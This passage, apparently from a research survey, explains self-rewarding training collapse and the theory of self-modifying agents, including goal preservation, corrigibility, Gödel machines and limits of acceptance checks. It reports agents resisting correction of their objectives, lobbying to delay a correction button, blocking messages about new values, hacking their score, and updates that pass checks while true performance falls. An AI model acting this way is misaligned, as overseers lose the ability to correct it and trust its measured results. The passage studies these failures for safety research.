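Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), whether or not that answer is correct. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% goes to 64%, 83%, 93% and then 97%. He et al. prove that the majority answer's probability converges to 1, assuming the same answer wins every vote and each update makes it more likely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result.

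A model can become more accurate without any new information if it learns to always give its most common answer. Suppose that on 70 of 100 problems the model's most common answer is right and appears half the time. On the other 30, its most common answer is wrong, and the right one appears 20% of the time. A single attempt is then right 41% of the time. Once the model always gives its most common answer, its accuracy rises to 70%, but it never solves the other 30 problems.

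Voting also gets rewards wrong less often than it gets labels wrong. *TRUER* (2026) describes a "lucky hit" effect, in which a wrong answer that differs from a wrong label correctly earns nothing. Suppose all ten solutions to a problem are wrong and the most common answer is 12, given by four of them. The vote makes 12 the label, so those four solutions earn an undeserved reward and the other six correctly get zero. This protection disappears as the model's solutions converge on one answer, and if all ten give 12, all ten rewards are wrong.

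Analysing a single problem can't explain why some models end up better than their original majority votes. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, cite a case in which training raised the accuracy of a model's majority answers from 66.4% to 85.2%. They attribute this to learning that carries over between problems. At normal batch sizes, a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it, and the rest comes from the other problems in the batch. In one early batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the update still pushed the model towards the right answer on 82% of them.

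Wrong labels do lasting damage when their errors push the model in the same direction. Let ε be the share of wrong labels, B the number of problems in a batch, ρ_g the average alignment between the updates that correct labels would produce on different problems, and ρ_e the alignment between the errors. If a typical error is as large as a typical correct update, the misdirection R, which is the size of the sideways push relative to the correct update, is given by

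R² = ε · (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g)

With 30% of labels wrong and an invented ρ_g of 0.02, the misdirection is as follows.

| Problems per batch | Unrelated errors (ρ_e = 0) | Shared errors (ρ_e = 0.04) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.43 |

Larger batches average out unrelated errors, but shared errors leave a floor of about 0.42. Wilson and colleagues confirmed the distinction by corrupting correct labels. Flipping up to 30% of them at random did not change the direction of the update, but flipping the same share by a rule based on response length did. On five models, the errors in majority votes were about as unrelated as random noise, but training on correct answers still ended ahead.

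This also helps reconcile two results on small training sets. He et al. trained a model on 32 problems where nearly all the majority answers were wrong, and it still improved on other problems. The AIME25 model lost its remaining accuracy on the problems it was trained on, as the analysis of a single problem predicts.

Neither analysis fully covers the final collapse. The model ends up answering 0 to every question, but 0 can't have been the most common answer to every question at the start, so the assumption that each question's winning answer stays the same must fail during training. Giving one answer to everything is also an extreme case of a shared error, and Wilson and colleagues did not find shared errors in the healthy stretches of training they examined.

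### A convergence guarantee and its assumptions

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* that a self-rewarding loop converges and that the influence of a poor starting model fades exponentially. This seems to contradict the collapse results because the paper uses a different definition of success.

In the analysis by Fu and colleagues, the reward for a response is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it. Suppose a model chooses one response 60% of the time and another 40%. If each round optimises this reward fully, with a penalty of weight 1, the odds are squared each time, and the first response's probability rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. Fu and colleagues call the model's most likely response "optimal" whether or not it is correct, and their theorem counts a round as a failure if the model is not confident enough in that response.

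They measure the quality of the starting model by κ₀, the average of 1 divided by the probability of its favourite response. A model that always gives its favourite a probability of 10% has κ₀ = 10. After T rounds with n samples each, the chance that the final model gives its own favourite a probability of 1 − δ or less is, up to logarithmic factors, at most

(1/(γδ√n)) · [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

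The bound depends on three main assumptions.

- **Minimum confidence, c.** On every prompt and in every round, the model gives its favourite response a probability of at least c.
- **Margin, γ.** The favourite is always ahead of the runner-up by at least γ, measured as a difference in log-probability.
- **Realisability.** The family of models in use contains the exact solution to each round's optimisation problem.

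The term with κ₀ shrinks over the rounds, which is why Fu and colleagues say that the loop overcomes a poor start. But c also covers the starting model, so κ₀ cannot exceed 1/c. The shrinking term is therefore never larger than the remaining 1/√c term, and a hesitant starting model makes both worse. The theorem explains a single round better. It shows that in the hardest cases one round must fail at a rate of at least about √(κ₀/n), so a very unsure model needs a great many samples.

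Whether the loop will improve a model's answers depends on how often its most probable answers are right at the start, which κ₀ doesn't measure. A model that assigns high probability to a wrong answer on every question still has a favourable κ₀. The theorem also doesn't cover a judge that grades by a rubric, as in the experiments by Yuan and colleagues, because the reward is then not the probability of the response.

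He et al. offer an empirical measure of how well a model's confidence matches correctness. They train the model on its own majority votes and count the steps until it collapses, which they define as fewer than 1% of the rewards being correct. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed after about 40 steps and Qwen2.5-1.5B after about 200. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary training on correct answers. He et al. say the measure needs no correct answers, but their definition of collapse relies on them.

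### Remedies

Shafayat and colleagues took majority votes from the original model once and trained on those stored labels throughout. Training became much more stable, and the model performed about as well as with fresh votes taken during training. With fixed labels, a model earns little reward for giving the same answer to every problem. If 0 is the stored label for 20 of 1,000 problems, a model that always answers 0 is rewarded on only 2% of them, whereas with fresh votes it would be rewarded on all of them. The stored labels keep the original model's mistakes, but fresh votes add no outside evidence that could correct them.

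The same researchers found that they could use a small share of human labels to decide when to stop training. They held out 1% of DAPO, or about 174 problems with known answers, and stopped when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets was also close to its best at that point. Stopping early keeps the initial gains but doesn't extend them, and the researchers left the idea of mixing labelled problems into the training for later work. Training only on the easiest third of the problems, by contrast, delayed the collapse considerably, and the model did almost as well as one trained on the whole set with correct answers. The researchers could identify the easy problems without labels by choosing those on which the model's solutions agreed most often.

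Other methods make the self-judgement more consistent. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) encourages agreement between the different reward signals within one model. Mehrish and Vascon replace the vote with a score that also considers how similar the solutions' reasoning is and how confident the model was in each. Training with this score improved on the untrained models by 21.7 points on average, compared with 20.4 for voting, and reached the same accuracy as voting in less than half the steps. But consistency does not protect against a mistake the model makes every time, because several solutions can share the same faulty reasoning.

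Checking answers adds information that the vote lacks. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives more weight to solutions that pass a check with an external tool, because wrong majorities become much more common as problems get harder. A program that runs code or checks a proof also doesn't change when the policy does. A model trained to do the checking is less secure. *TRUER* warns that such a model can learn the majority's mistakes if its training examples come from the majority vote.

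A model can still be a useful checker if checking is much easier than solving. He and colleagues tested this with Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote expressions and then judged whether they worked. After about 200 steps, its judgements became less accurate as the policy began to exploit them, but they recovered and accuracy on the puzzles kept rising. A version that had already learned to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. The version without that training succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts they tried.

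Africa and Ting found the most inflation on news summaries, which have no such check. Developers could score the summaries against human-written references, as in the Honest condition, but people would again have to supply the standard.

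## Whether an agent would keep its own objective

In a self-grading loop, training changes the judge as a side effect, and the model doesn't choose the change. A more capable agent might understand itself well enough to predict what it would do under a new objective, and then decide whether to adopt that objective. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost any agent in this position would keep its existing objective. He called this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it.

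If he is right, agents will rarely choose to let their values drift, but people will find it hard to correct an agent whose objective is wrong. Later mathematical work made the argument precise and found conditions under which it fails.

### Omohundro's argument

The argument is easiest to follow in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk based on the paper. It has five premises.

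1. The agent has a goal, and it chooses the actions that it expects to serve that goal best.
2. It can change its own software, and it knows that a change will affect everything it does afterwards.
3. Its preferences fit a **utility function**, which gives each possible outcome a number, much as a reward function scores behaviour.
4. It judges any proposed change by the utility function it has now.
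5. A future self with a different utility function would usually do less for the present one.

The agent will therefore usually refuse a new goal. In Omohundro's example, an arsonist suggests to an agent that loves books that it should burn them. The agent still loves books when it decides, and it foresees that accepting would leave fewer of them, even though it would be pleased with every fire once it had adopted the new goal.

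Goal preservation also affects how an agent treats copies of itself. According to *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), an agent with many copies loses less if one of them is destroyed. It would still usually protect itself, because it is more certain of its own commitment to its utility function than of the copies' commitment.

The third premise is the most disputed. Omohundro defends it with the expected utility theorem, which shows that an agent whose choices fit no utility function can lose resources and gain nothing by its own standards. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles until its money ran out. He argues that a self-improving agent would look for such inconsistencies and remove them, including ones that nobody is exploiting yet. *AI prediction case study 5* objects that the theorem does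 not directly imply this. The theorem shows that inconsistency can lead to losses, but an agent might accept a small loss or never encounter the circumstances that cause it.

Omohundro lists three exceptions to the fifth premise. A utility function might refer to itself, for instance by rewarding the agent for each moment that its stored utility function is zero. A very large utility function might take up so much memory that the agent would delete parts it never expected to use. The third exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is more realistic. An agent can deter attackers by visibly giving itself a real desire for revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off. It judges this change by its present goal, as the fourth premise requires, and still adopts a new one. The new goal may well outlast the threat, because a desire that the agent could quietly remove would deter nobody.

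### Three ways to value a change of goal

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turns the argument into theorems and shows that whether the fourth premise holds depends on the agent's design. Two natural designs violate the conditions for goal preservation.

The main example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. It types moves such as "Knight F3" and after each one receives a score between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. Its first utility function, u₁, is this score. Because of a bug in the interface, the agent can also type a certain command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

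In the formal model, each action has two parts: something the agent does in the world, and the utility function it will have at the next step. Let hₜ be everything that has happened up to the end of step t, let uₜ be the utility function at step t, and let γ be the discount factor. The **hedonistic** value of an action is the expected value of

uₜ₊₁(hₜ) + γuₜ₊₂(hₜ₊₁) + γ²uₜ₊₃(hₜ₊₂) + …

Each step counts by the utility function that the agent will have just after it. The **ignorant** and **realistic** values both use the present utility function throughout:

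uₜ(hₜ) + γuₜ(hₜ₊₁) + γ²uₜ(hₜ₊₂) + …

The ignorant value and the realistic value differ in which policy they use to predict the agent's later actions. The ignorant value uses the present policy for all of them, even if the agent is about to replace that policy. The realistic value uses the policy the agent will have when it takes each action.

Suppose, for illustration, that γ is 0.9 and the chess agent averages 0.5 per move as long as it cares about chess. If it keeps its utility function, its total is 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. If it types the command, it still plays the current move well, but afterwards it has no reason to prefer good moves to bad ones and averages only 0.1. Its total under the original utility function is then 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.4.

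| Value function | Whose utility function scores the future? | Whose policy predicts the future? | Value of keeping u₁ | Value of typing the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future agent's | Either | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present agent's | The present agent's | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | The present agent's | The future agent's | 5 | 1.4 |

Only the realistic agent calculates both results correctly by the standard its designers gave it.

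The hedonistic agent types the command because a utility function that always returns 1 gives it the maximum possible value, whatever it does in the world. Each step can count for at most 1, so no plan can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here. Another plan could tie only by earning a full score at every step. Everitt and colleagues associate this design with ordinary reinforcement learning, where the agent maximises whatever reward it gets at each step. In the worst case, the changed agent would care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score, and could be hard to stop. It might equally not care whether anyone switched it off, and the theorem doesn't show which.

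The ignorant agent is indifferent between two plans that differ only in whether it types the command. The model assumes that neither the agent's beliefs nor its utility functions depend on whether it has modified itself, and the agent calculates as if its present policy will choose all later moves. Every term in the two sums is therefore the same. The agent has no reason to type the command or to avoid it, so it might type it by accident. Everitt and colleagues expect this of agents whose designers never considered that an action could affect the agent itself. For example, a Mars rover of this kind might drive into a rock and damage its own computer.

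For the realistic agent, the proof goes one step at a time. The agent's first policy makes the best choices according to u₁. Suppose the agent is about to install a new policy that would choose a worse action, by that measure, after some observation that might occur. Keeping the old policy would yield more utility after that observation and at least as much after any other, so installing the new one has a lower value now, and an agent that always makes the best choice won't do it. Any policy it does install must therefore make choices as good as the original's, and the same reasoning applies to each later change.

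The theorem covers only situations that the agent can reach, so the chess agent might install a policy that would blunder in a position it never reaches. It might also hack the program that reports the score. Since u₁ counts only the score received, a false win is worth as much as a real one, just as pictures of diamonds taped over a camera were worth as much as diamonds. Omohundro's remedy is to define the goal by games won in the world rather than by a number stored in the machine.

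### What the theorem added

Hibbard had already proved a version of the result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012). His agent never changes its policy or utility function if the discount factor is constant, nothing in the environment can read or alter its program, and it modifies itself only for a strict gain. Hibbard thought the last condition reasonable because an agent has no reason to make a change that brings no improvement.

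Without that condition, Hibbard's result shows only that at least one of the agent's best policies makes no changes. This is true even of an ignorant agent, which values changing and not changing equally. Everitt and colleagues dropped the condition and proved that all the best policies of a realistic agent are safe in this sense, however the agent breaks ties. The agent may still change itself, but only in ways that are no worse by its original standard.

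Designers therefore don't have to punish self-modification. A punishment could block useful changes, such as a rewrite that makes the same moves in less time, and it would be hard to exempt only those. It might also fail, since Omohundro suggests that an agent with a built-in revulsion to changing its own code could build another machine to run the changed code.

An agent that preserves its goals can still learn about the world. Hibbard explains that an agent revises its beliefs using past observations, but judges a new utility function by the results it predicts.

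### Equivalent rewards and bribes

A change to an agent's written objective can be harmless by the agent's own standard. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) describes a simulated agent that runs a car factory. At each step it can build ten petrol cars, worth 2 points each, or ten electric cars, worth 1 point each. It can also rewrite the value of an electric car without penalty. The agent was indifferent to new values of 0.5 and 1.5, because it would keep building petrol cars with either. It refused values of 2 or more, which could have led it to build electric cars instead.

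The written reward can therefore drift among equivalent forms, and the theorem doesn't prevent this. Such drift is harmless as long as the agent's forecasts are right. Suppose the value of an electric car has drifted from 1 point to 1.5 when an unexpected shortage leaves the factory able to build only six petrol cars or ten electric ones. The petrol cars are worth 12 points and the electric cars 10 under the original reward, but the drifted reward values the electric cars at 15, so the agent makes the wrong choice. This can't happen to Holtman's simulated agent, which forecasts perfectly, but it could happen to a real one. To keep such drift out of his later proofs, Holtman defined an agent that leaves its reward function unchanged whenever one of its best actions allows that.

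Holtman also tested whether the agent would accept a bribe to change its reward function. In one simulation, a creature called the Bribal Cat offered to create extra petrol cars if the agent deleted a safety feature from the function. The agent refused four cars and accepted six. When Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 points for any change, the agent refused until the offer reached 5,006 cars. With a penalty that large, the agent might devote a lot of resources to protecting itself from meteorites, and anyone could extort cars from it by threatening to tamper with its reward, even if the threat wasn't very credible.

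The theorem assumes that the world does not react to the modification itself, and both the bribe and Shulman's example of revenge break that assumption. Other agents may pay for a change of goal or be frightened by one. If an agent deals with people or other machines that can inspect its goals, it may therefore have reasons to change those goals that the chess agent lacks.

### Small errors in making choices

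The theorem also assumes that the agent always makes the best choice. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if its choices can fall slightly short. They call an agent an ε-optimiser if the total it can expect is at most ε below the best possible. If utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, they prove that the loss an agent can expect from step t onwards, measured at step t, can be as large as

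min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

The first term comes from discounting. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ when the agent makes its first choice. The agent may ignore anything that counts for less than ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹. The second term is the largest possible loss. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound grows as follows.

| Step | Largest expected loss from then on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
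| 20 | 0.07 |
| 40 | 0.61 |
| 60 | 5.0 |
| 66 | 9.4 |
| 67 and later | 10 (everything) |

Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can come close to this bound. They construct a chain of policies, each of which installs the next. With these numbers, the first 66 policies act perfectly and all the later ones act as badly as possible. A chess agent that followed such a chain would play well for 66 moves and then lose every game. Discounted to the start, the future losses come to 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, or about 0.0096, which is within the agent's tolerance of 0.01.

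A near-optimal agent that cannot modify itself doesn't deteriorate like this, because by definition it stays within ε of optimal in every situation it reaches, including at step 67. Self-modification removes that guarantee, because the agent that acts at step 67 may no longer be the one that met the definition.

The bound is also an average over possible outcomes. If an event has a 0.1% chance of occurring at the first step, the agent could install a policy that loses all the value of the later steps if the event occurs. Those steps are worth at most 9, so the average loss is at most 0.009, again within tolerance.

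Other imperfections don't compound. Suppose the agent always makes the best choice according to its utility function, but that function is wrong by up to ε at each step. The agent can undervalue a good action by ε and overvalue a bad one by ε, so it can lose up to 2ε of utility with each choice and 2ε/(1 − γ) in total. With the same numbers, the total loss is at most 0.2, and this limit is still 0.2 at step 1,000. The error doesn't grow because the agent refuses any change that would be a loss according to its slightly wrong utility function. Slightly wrong beliefs can lead to larger losses, up to about 1.65 if each forecast is off by one percentage point, but this limit doesn't grow over time either. The limit also doesn't grow for an agent that discounts the future too heavily.

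An agent with a wrong utility function will still protect it perfectly. Errors in choosing are different because they affect the decision to keep the goal, so an agent that makes them may abandon a good utility function.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that real agents would do this badly. In their model, the agent can make any modification at any time and people have no way to correct it. The model also puts a hard limit on errors without accounting for how likely the large ones are. The danger also depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the bound reaches its ceiling at step 918 rather than step 67, though the ceiling is then 100. If the designers care as little about the distant future as the discount factor implies, the late losses hardly matter to them. But they may have used discounting only to make the calculation manageable, in which case those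 losses would matter to them a great deal.

Tětek and colleagues leave open whether an agent that knew about its own weakness would be more reluctant to modify itself. They point out that the agent would make the same kinds of error when reasoning about its errors.

### The cost of keeping a goal

An agent is **reflectively stable** if it would keep its goals and its way of making decisions after examining them, even with the power to change them. The realistic chess agent is reflectively stable with respect to its goal, and it would be just as stable if its designers had made a mistake. Suppose they had meant to reward good play but had written a function that rewards long games. The agent would use that function to evaluate a repair, so it would see the repair as the original agent saw the interface bug, as a change that would make its future self worse at achieving its current goal. Everitt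 and colleagues accept that a realistic agent will resist such corrections.

Holtman's car factory shows how an agent might resist a change to its objective. After some steps, people decide they want no more petrol cars and press a button that changes the value of a petrol car from 2 points to −2. The agent always switches to electric cars once the button is pressed. But it can also lobby the public for a delay, making one fewer car for each attempt. Each extra step before the button is pressed earns 10 points more than a step after it, while a lost petrol car is worth only 2. The agent lobbied at every level of influence above zero that Holtman tried.

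He removed this incentive by giving the agent a one-off bonus when the button is pressed. The bonus equals what the agent could have expected under the old reward minus what it can now expect under the new one. If those totals are 100 and 40, the bonus is 60, and the agent expects 100 whether or not the button is pressed. In the simulations, the agent stopped lobbying. Goal preservation now helps the designers, because the bonus is part of the reward function and the agent therefore has a reason to protect the bonus that makes it accept the button.

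The bonus has side effects, because the agent now invests as though nobody will ever press the button. In one run, it stopped production just before the press to improve the petrol line, and never used the improvement. In another, it wouldn't sacrifice a single car to preserve its ability to build electric ones until Holtman added another term to the reward. The method also allows only the correction the designers prepared in advance. Holtman found that the agent also protects the rewards that apply after the press, so it would have a reason to resist people who later found a mistake in them.

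Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent may also stop learning its values. Suppose the chess agent's owners plan to tell it tomorrow whether to play chess or checkers from then on, with even odds. If its utility function counts only chess wins until somebody overwrites it, waiting for the answer is worth 2.5, while blocking the message and playing chess is worth 5. For a second agent, whose utility function counts wins at whichever game the owners prefer, guessing is worth 2.5 and hearing the answer is worth 5. Only the second agent wants to learn, because its learning process is uninfluenceable. A realistic agent may also remove the part of its program that makes it explore, because trying out actions that look inferior lowers the expected total.

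An ignorant agent avoids much of this. The diamond-collecting agent that had no reason to avoid the user was an ignorant agent. Its indifference made it easy to correct, but would also have left it with no reason to protect a good program from an accident. An agent that guards its goal against accidents and bad actors but accepts its designers' changes has to tell these cases apart, and none of the three value functions does that.

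### Values learned by neural networks

The theorems describe an agent with a single utility function that scores every plan. Developers don't write such a function into a chatbot, and its behaviour may come instead from many learned tendencies, such as helpfulness, honesty and caution, with different situations bringing out different ones. If so, the fourth premise is hard to apply, because it isn't clear which tendency the chatbot would use to judge a proposed change.

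Whether a system with several aims would keep them depends largely on how it combines them. Imagine a system that divides 100 hours equally among five aims, and someone proposes dropping two and sharing their time among the rest. If the system adds up how well it serves each aim, with diminishing returns for extra hours, it will refuse. Measured by the square root of the hours, for instance, the total would fall from 22.4 to 17.3. This system effectively has a utility function, so the argument for goal preservation applies to it. But if the system decided by majority vote among its aims, three could outvote two. Two of the remaining three could then drop the third, leaving only two of the original five, even though a majority of the aims present at the time had approved each step.

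When an agent weighs conflicting values to decide whether to change itself, one value might count against a first change because that change would lead to the value being overridden in a second. Conflicting values may therefore protect one another, but only if the agent predicts the future well enough to detect this risk.

A system can also change without deciding to. If it keeps learning after release, training may strengthen whatever tendencies were active when it did well. An assistant that spends a year selling insurance might become pushier in its other work too. Goal preservation guards only against changes that the system foresees. One reply is that a capable system would learn to foresee this kind of drift, and would avoid the work or ask for a correction, much as a recovering gambler stays away from casinos. That may be true eventually, but the drift could come first, and the system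 would then protect its changed values.

Learning can also change what a value refers to. A system that avoids harming people relies on learned ideas of what harm is and what a person is. As it learns more, it may classify new cases differently while its tendency to avoid harm stays just as strong. Some of these changes would be improvements, such as recognising that humiliation can harm someone. Others might leave out people the designers meant to include. Goal preservation does little to prevent either kind of change, since the system may treat both as learning more about what it already cares about.

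In recent tests, some trained models acted to stop training from changing their values, but many others did not.

Some systems might stay safe because they never consider whether their goals are the right ones. A model that does its task without reflecting on what goals it would have if it thought harder has no obvious reason to resist correction. But difficult work may encourage this kind of reflection. A system stuck on a long research project has to recognise that its approach is failing and reconsider the project's purpose, and the same habit could lead it to question its original instruction. People often rethink their methods without rethinking their values, however, and developers could watch for the difference in training. Still, a system that has never examined its goals has not shown that it would keep them if it did, so its good behaviour in easy work may be a poor guide to its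 behaviour in work that requires more reflection.

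## Repeated self-improvement and the check that accepts each change

Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent refuses any change that would serve its objective worse, but their model assumes that the agent can work out what each change would do. A real system has to find this out, so if the owners of the video site let their software write its own replacement, they need an **acceptance check**, a test that decides whether the replacement goes live. The replacement then writes the next version, which goes through the same check. After fifty rounds, none of the original program may be left, and what the software pursues will depend on which changes the check accepted.

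### Changes accepted only on proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a very strict check. His machine starts with a problem-solving program, which may be a poor one, and a program that searches for proofs. The proof searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, what the designers know about the environment, and a utility function, typically the machine's expected total reward over the rest of its life. It looks for a replacement program and a proof that switching to it now would bring more utility than keeping the current code. When it finds both, the machine switches. The replacement can change anything, including the proof searcher.

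If the machine leaves its code as it is, it keeps searching for other rewrites. Suppose one rewrite is worth 10 and the machine would soon find another worth 12, minus 1 for the extra search. Waiting is then worth 11, so the machine can't prove that the first rewrite beats waiting, and it doesn't make the switch. Schmidhuber uses this to prove that every switch the machine makes is the best one available, given its utility function, axioms and initial search method.

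The proof covers only what the axioms describe. One example axiom adds 3 to the total reward whenever a certain input is "11". If the machine could make its environment send that input at every step, a rewrite that did so could pass the check with a valid proof.

The machine also has to reject improvements that it can't prove are beneficial. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a machine with limited time will also fail to prove many provable ones. Schmidhuber isn't troubled by Gödel's limit, because where no proof exists, people can't do much either. He seems to dismiss it too quickly, since engineers often accept changes on evidence well short of proof, and many of those changes are improvements.

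### The Löbian obstacle

A machine that speeds up one of its sorting routines can prove the benefit directly, because it can work out exactly what the routine does. A successor that will make its own decisions is harder to approve. The original machine can't work through all those decisions in advance, so it has to rely on the successor's way of making them.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. In the simplest design, an agent acts only after proving from a set of axioms T that the action is safe, and it tries to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. This design is obstructed by a theorem of the logician Martin Löb.

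1. The parent must prove that whatever the successor does will be safe.
2. It knows that the successor will act only after proving from T that the action is safe.
3. It therefore needs to get from "T proves that this action is safe" to "this action is safe", for every action the successor might take.
4. By Löb's theorem, if T can prove that step for a given statement, T can already prove the statement itself.
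5. So the parent can take the step only for actions that T already proves safe, and it can't give the successor any general trust.

The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Let P be any statement, and suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P". Adding "P is false" to T as an axiom gives a larger system, which proves that T doesn't prove P, and therefore that adding "P is false" to T creates no contradiction. The larger system has then proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's result it is inconsistent. T therefore contradicts "P is false", so T proves P.

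The parent can get round the obstacle by reasoning from stronger axioms than its successor. Let T₁ be T plus the axiom that whatever T proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₃ can approve one that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T, but the chain ends there. Each generation can also prove less than its parent, even though the system is supposed to be improving.

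In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent, if it expects to be right 95% of the time, can hand over to a successor it expects to be right 99% of the time, without proof that the successor will never err. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would preserve their properties from one version to the next, but Demski and colleagues sketch results of that sort for agents that maximise expected utility.

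Probabilistic reasoning removes the logical barrier, but the agent must then accept some error. Tětek and colleagues' bounds show how badly small errors in an agent's choices can compound when it can modify itself.

### Why no automatic check is always right

Most developers check each change with a test suite, a reward model or an automated reviewer rather than a proof, and keep the change if it passes. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask whether any such check could accept every real improvement and nothing else, requiring only that the check always finishes with a yes or a no.

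The proof uses a simple true score, which is 1 if a program eventually stops and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. The current program, p, scores 0. The proposed replacement, q, runs the acceptance check on itself, then outputs 0 if the check accepts it and 1 if the check rejects it. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. If the check accepts q, it has accepted a program no better than p. If it rejects q, it has rejected an improvement. So every automatic check makes at least one mistake.

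If its axioms are true, the Gödel machine's check never accepts a change that isn't an improvement. A check that rejected everything would also meet that standard, though it would be less useful. Moser and colleagues show that any check with this guarantee must miss infinitely many real improvements. To prove that program q improves on program p, the machine has to prove that p scores 0, and if p fails by running forever, there may be no proof that it never stops.

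They also rule out some ways around the problem. Developers might ask only for a search that picks one improvement from a list of proposals, but the list can contain a program that scores 1 exactly when the search doesn't pick it. Developers might also let the check toss coins. But if such a check were wrong at most a third of the time on every input, someone could calculate how often it accepts across all possible coin tosses and take the more likely verdict. That would give an automatic check that was always right, which is impossible. Keeping the check secret stops a proposer from writing q, but q still exists, and a proposer that sees enough verdicts can learn to predict them.

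The theorem is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that a sensible check would fail often. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical tools are old. They note that for a fixed p, their theorem is close to one that Rice proved in 1953, which rules out a general procedure for deciding any non-trivial question about what programs compute. Their theorem does show that no reward model, however good, can be an infallible check. It doesn't apply to a check that consults a person, because a person isn't a program of the kind the proof assumes, but that isn't evidence that people would do better.

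### A rising score and a falling one

A perfect check becomes possible if the developers care only about what happens within fixed limits. They set a maximum number of steps, T, and a maximum number of proposals, then run every proposal for up to T steps and accept one that scores higher. The troublesome program q can't defeat this check because it would have to run the whole check inside itself. That takes more than T steps, so q times out and scores 0.

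The guarantee then applies only to the score measured within the time limit. This measured score counts only the tasks that a version gets right in time, while the true score counts every task it eventually gets right. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which the measured score rises every time while the true score falls. With six tasks, the chain has four versions.

| Version | Right in time | Right but too slow | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
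|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After 1 update | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After 2 updates | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After 3 updates | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update makes one slow task fast and drops another slow task completely. The check accepts all three updates because they meet its standard. Nobody is trying to fool the check, and no program refers to itself.

The gap between the two scores shrinks from 6 to 0 along the way. A developer who could somehow track the gap, and believed a small gap meant the benchmark was trustworthy, would think things were getting better.

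In this example, the true score can't fall below the measured score, because any task that a version gets right in time it also gets right eventually. After three accepted updates, the true score must therefore be at least 3. A single accepted update could still lower the true score from 6 to 1 while raising the measured score from 0 to 1. If the measured score comes from a reward model that sometimes gives high marks to bad answers, the true score can fall below it.

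Moser and colleagues propose keeping the short time limit for everyday use and occasionally testing with a much longer one. Suppose the usual limit is 10 seconds and the slow answers take 15. A test with a 30-second limit after the third update would show that the score had dropped from 6 to 3, and the developers could go back to the original version if they had kept a copy. But the longer test also has a limit, so it would miss the slow answers if they took 40 seconds. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast the true score could fall if the system proposing the updates adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

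### Changes that affect what a system can learn

An accepted change can also make later learning less reliable. A system may have a good immediate reason to make a change that weakens the conditions it needs to learn from limited data. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, call this the utility-learning tension.

One example is a program that sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two groups using the sign of a polynomial. Raising the degree never worsens the best possible fit to the examples it has, and often improves it, so a program that judges changes by fit will tend to keep raising the degree. But a polynomial of degree 19 can match any labels on 20 different numbers, including labels chosen at random, so a perfect fit to 20 examples is then no evidence that the program will sort a new number correctly.

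Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying system keeps a guarantee of learning that holds for any source of data if and only if the set of all rules it could ever reach by modifying itself has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension, a standard measure of capacity, is the largest number of examples that a family of rules can label in every possible way.

The proposed check accepts a change only if it meets two conditions. The new rule must belong to a permitted family that the developers fixed in advance, and its error on a separate validation set must be at least 2ε + τ lower than the old rule's. Here ε is the most that a permitted rule's validation error is likely to differ from its true error, and τ is a safety margin. Even if validation error understates the new rule's true error by ε and overstates the old rule's by ε, the true error still falls by at least τ.

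This check is sound with high probability, but it is very strict. If ε is 3 percentage points and τ is 2, a change must cut the validation error by 8 points, so the check would reject most changes that bring a real improvement of 5 points. If the true error starts at 30% and the best permitted rule has a true error of 10%, the validation error can fall by at most 26 points, so the check can accept at most three changes. Halving ε takes roughly four times as much validation data.

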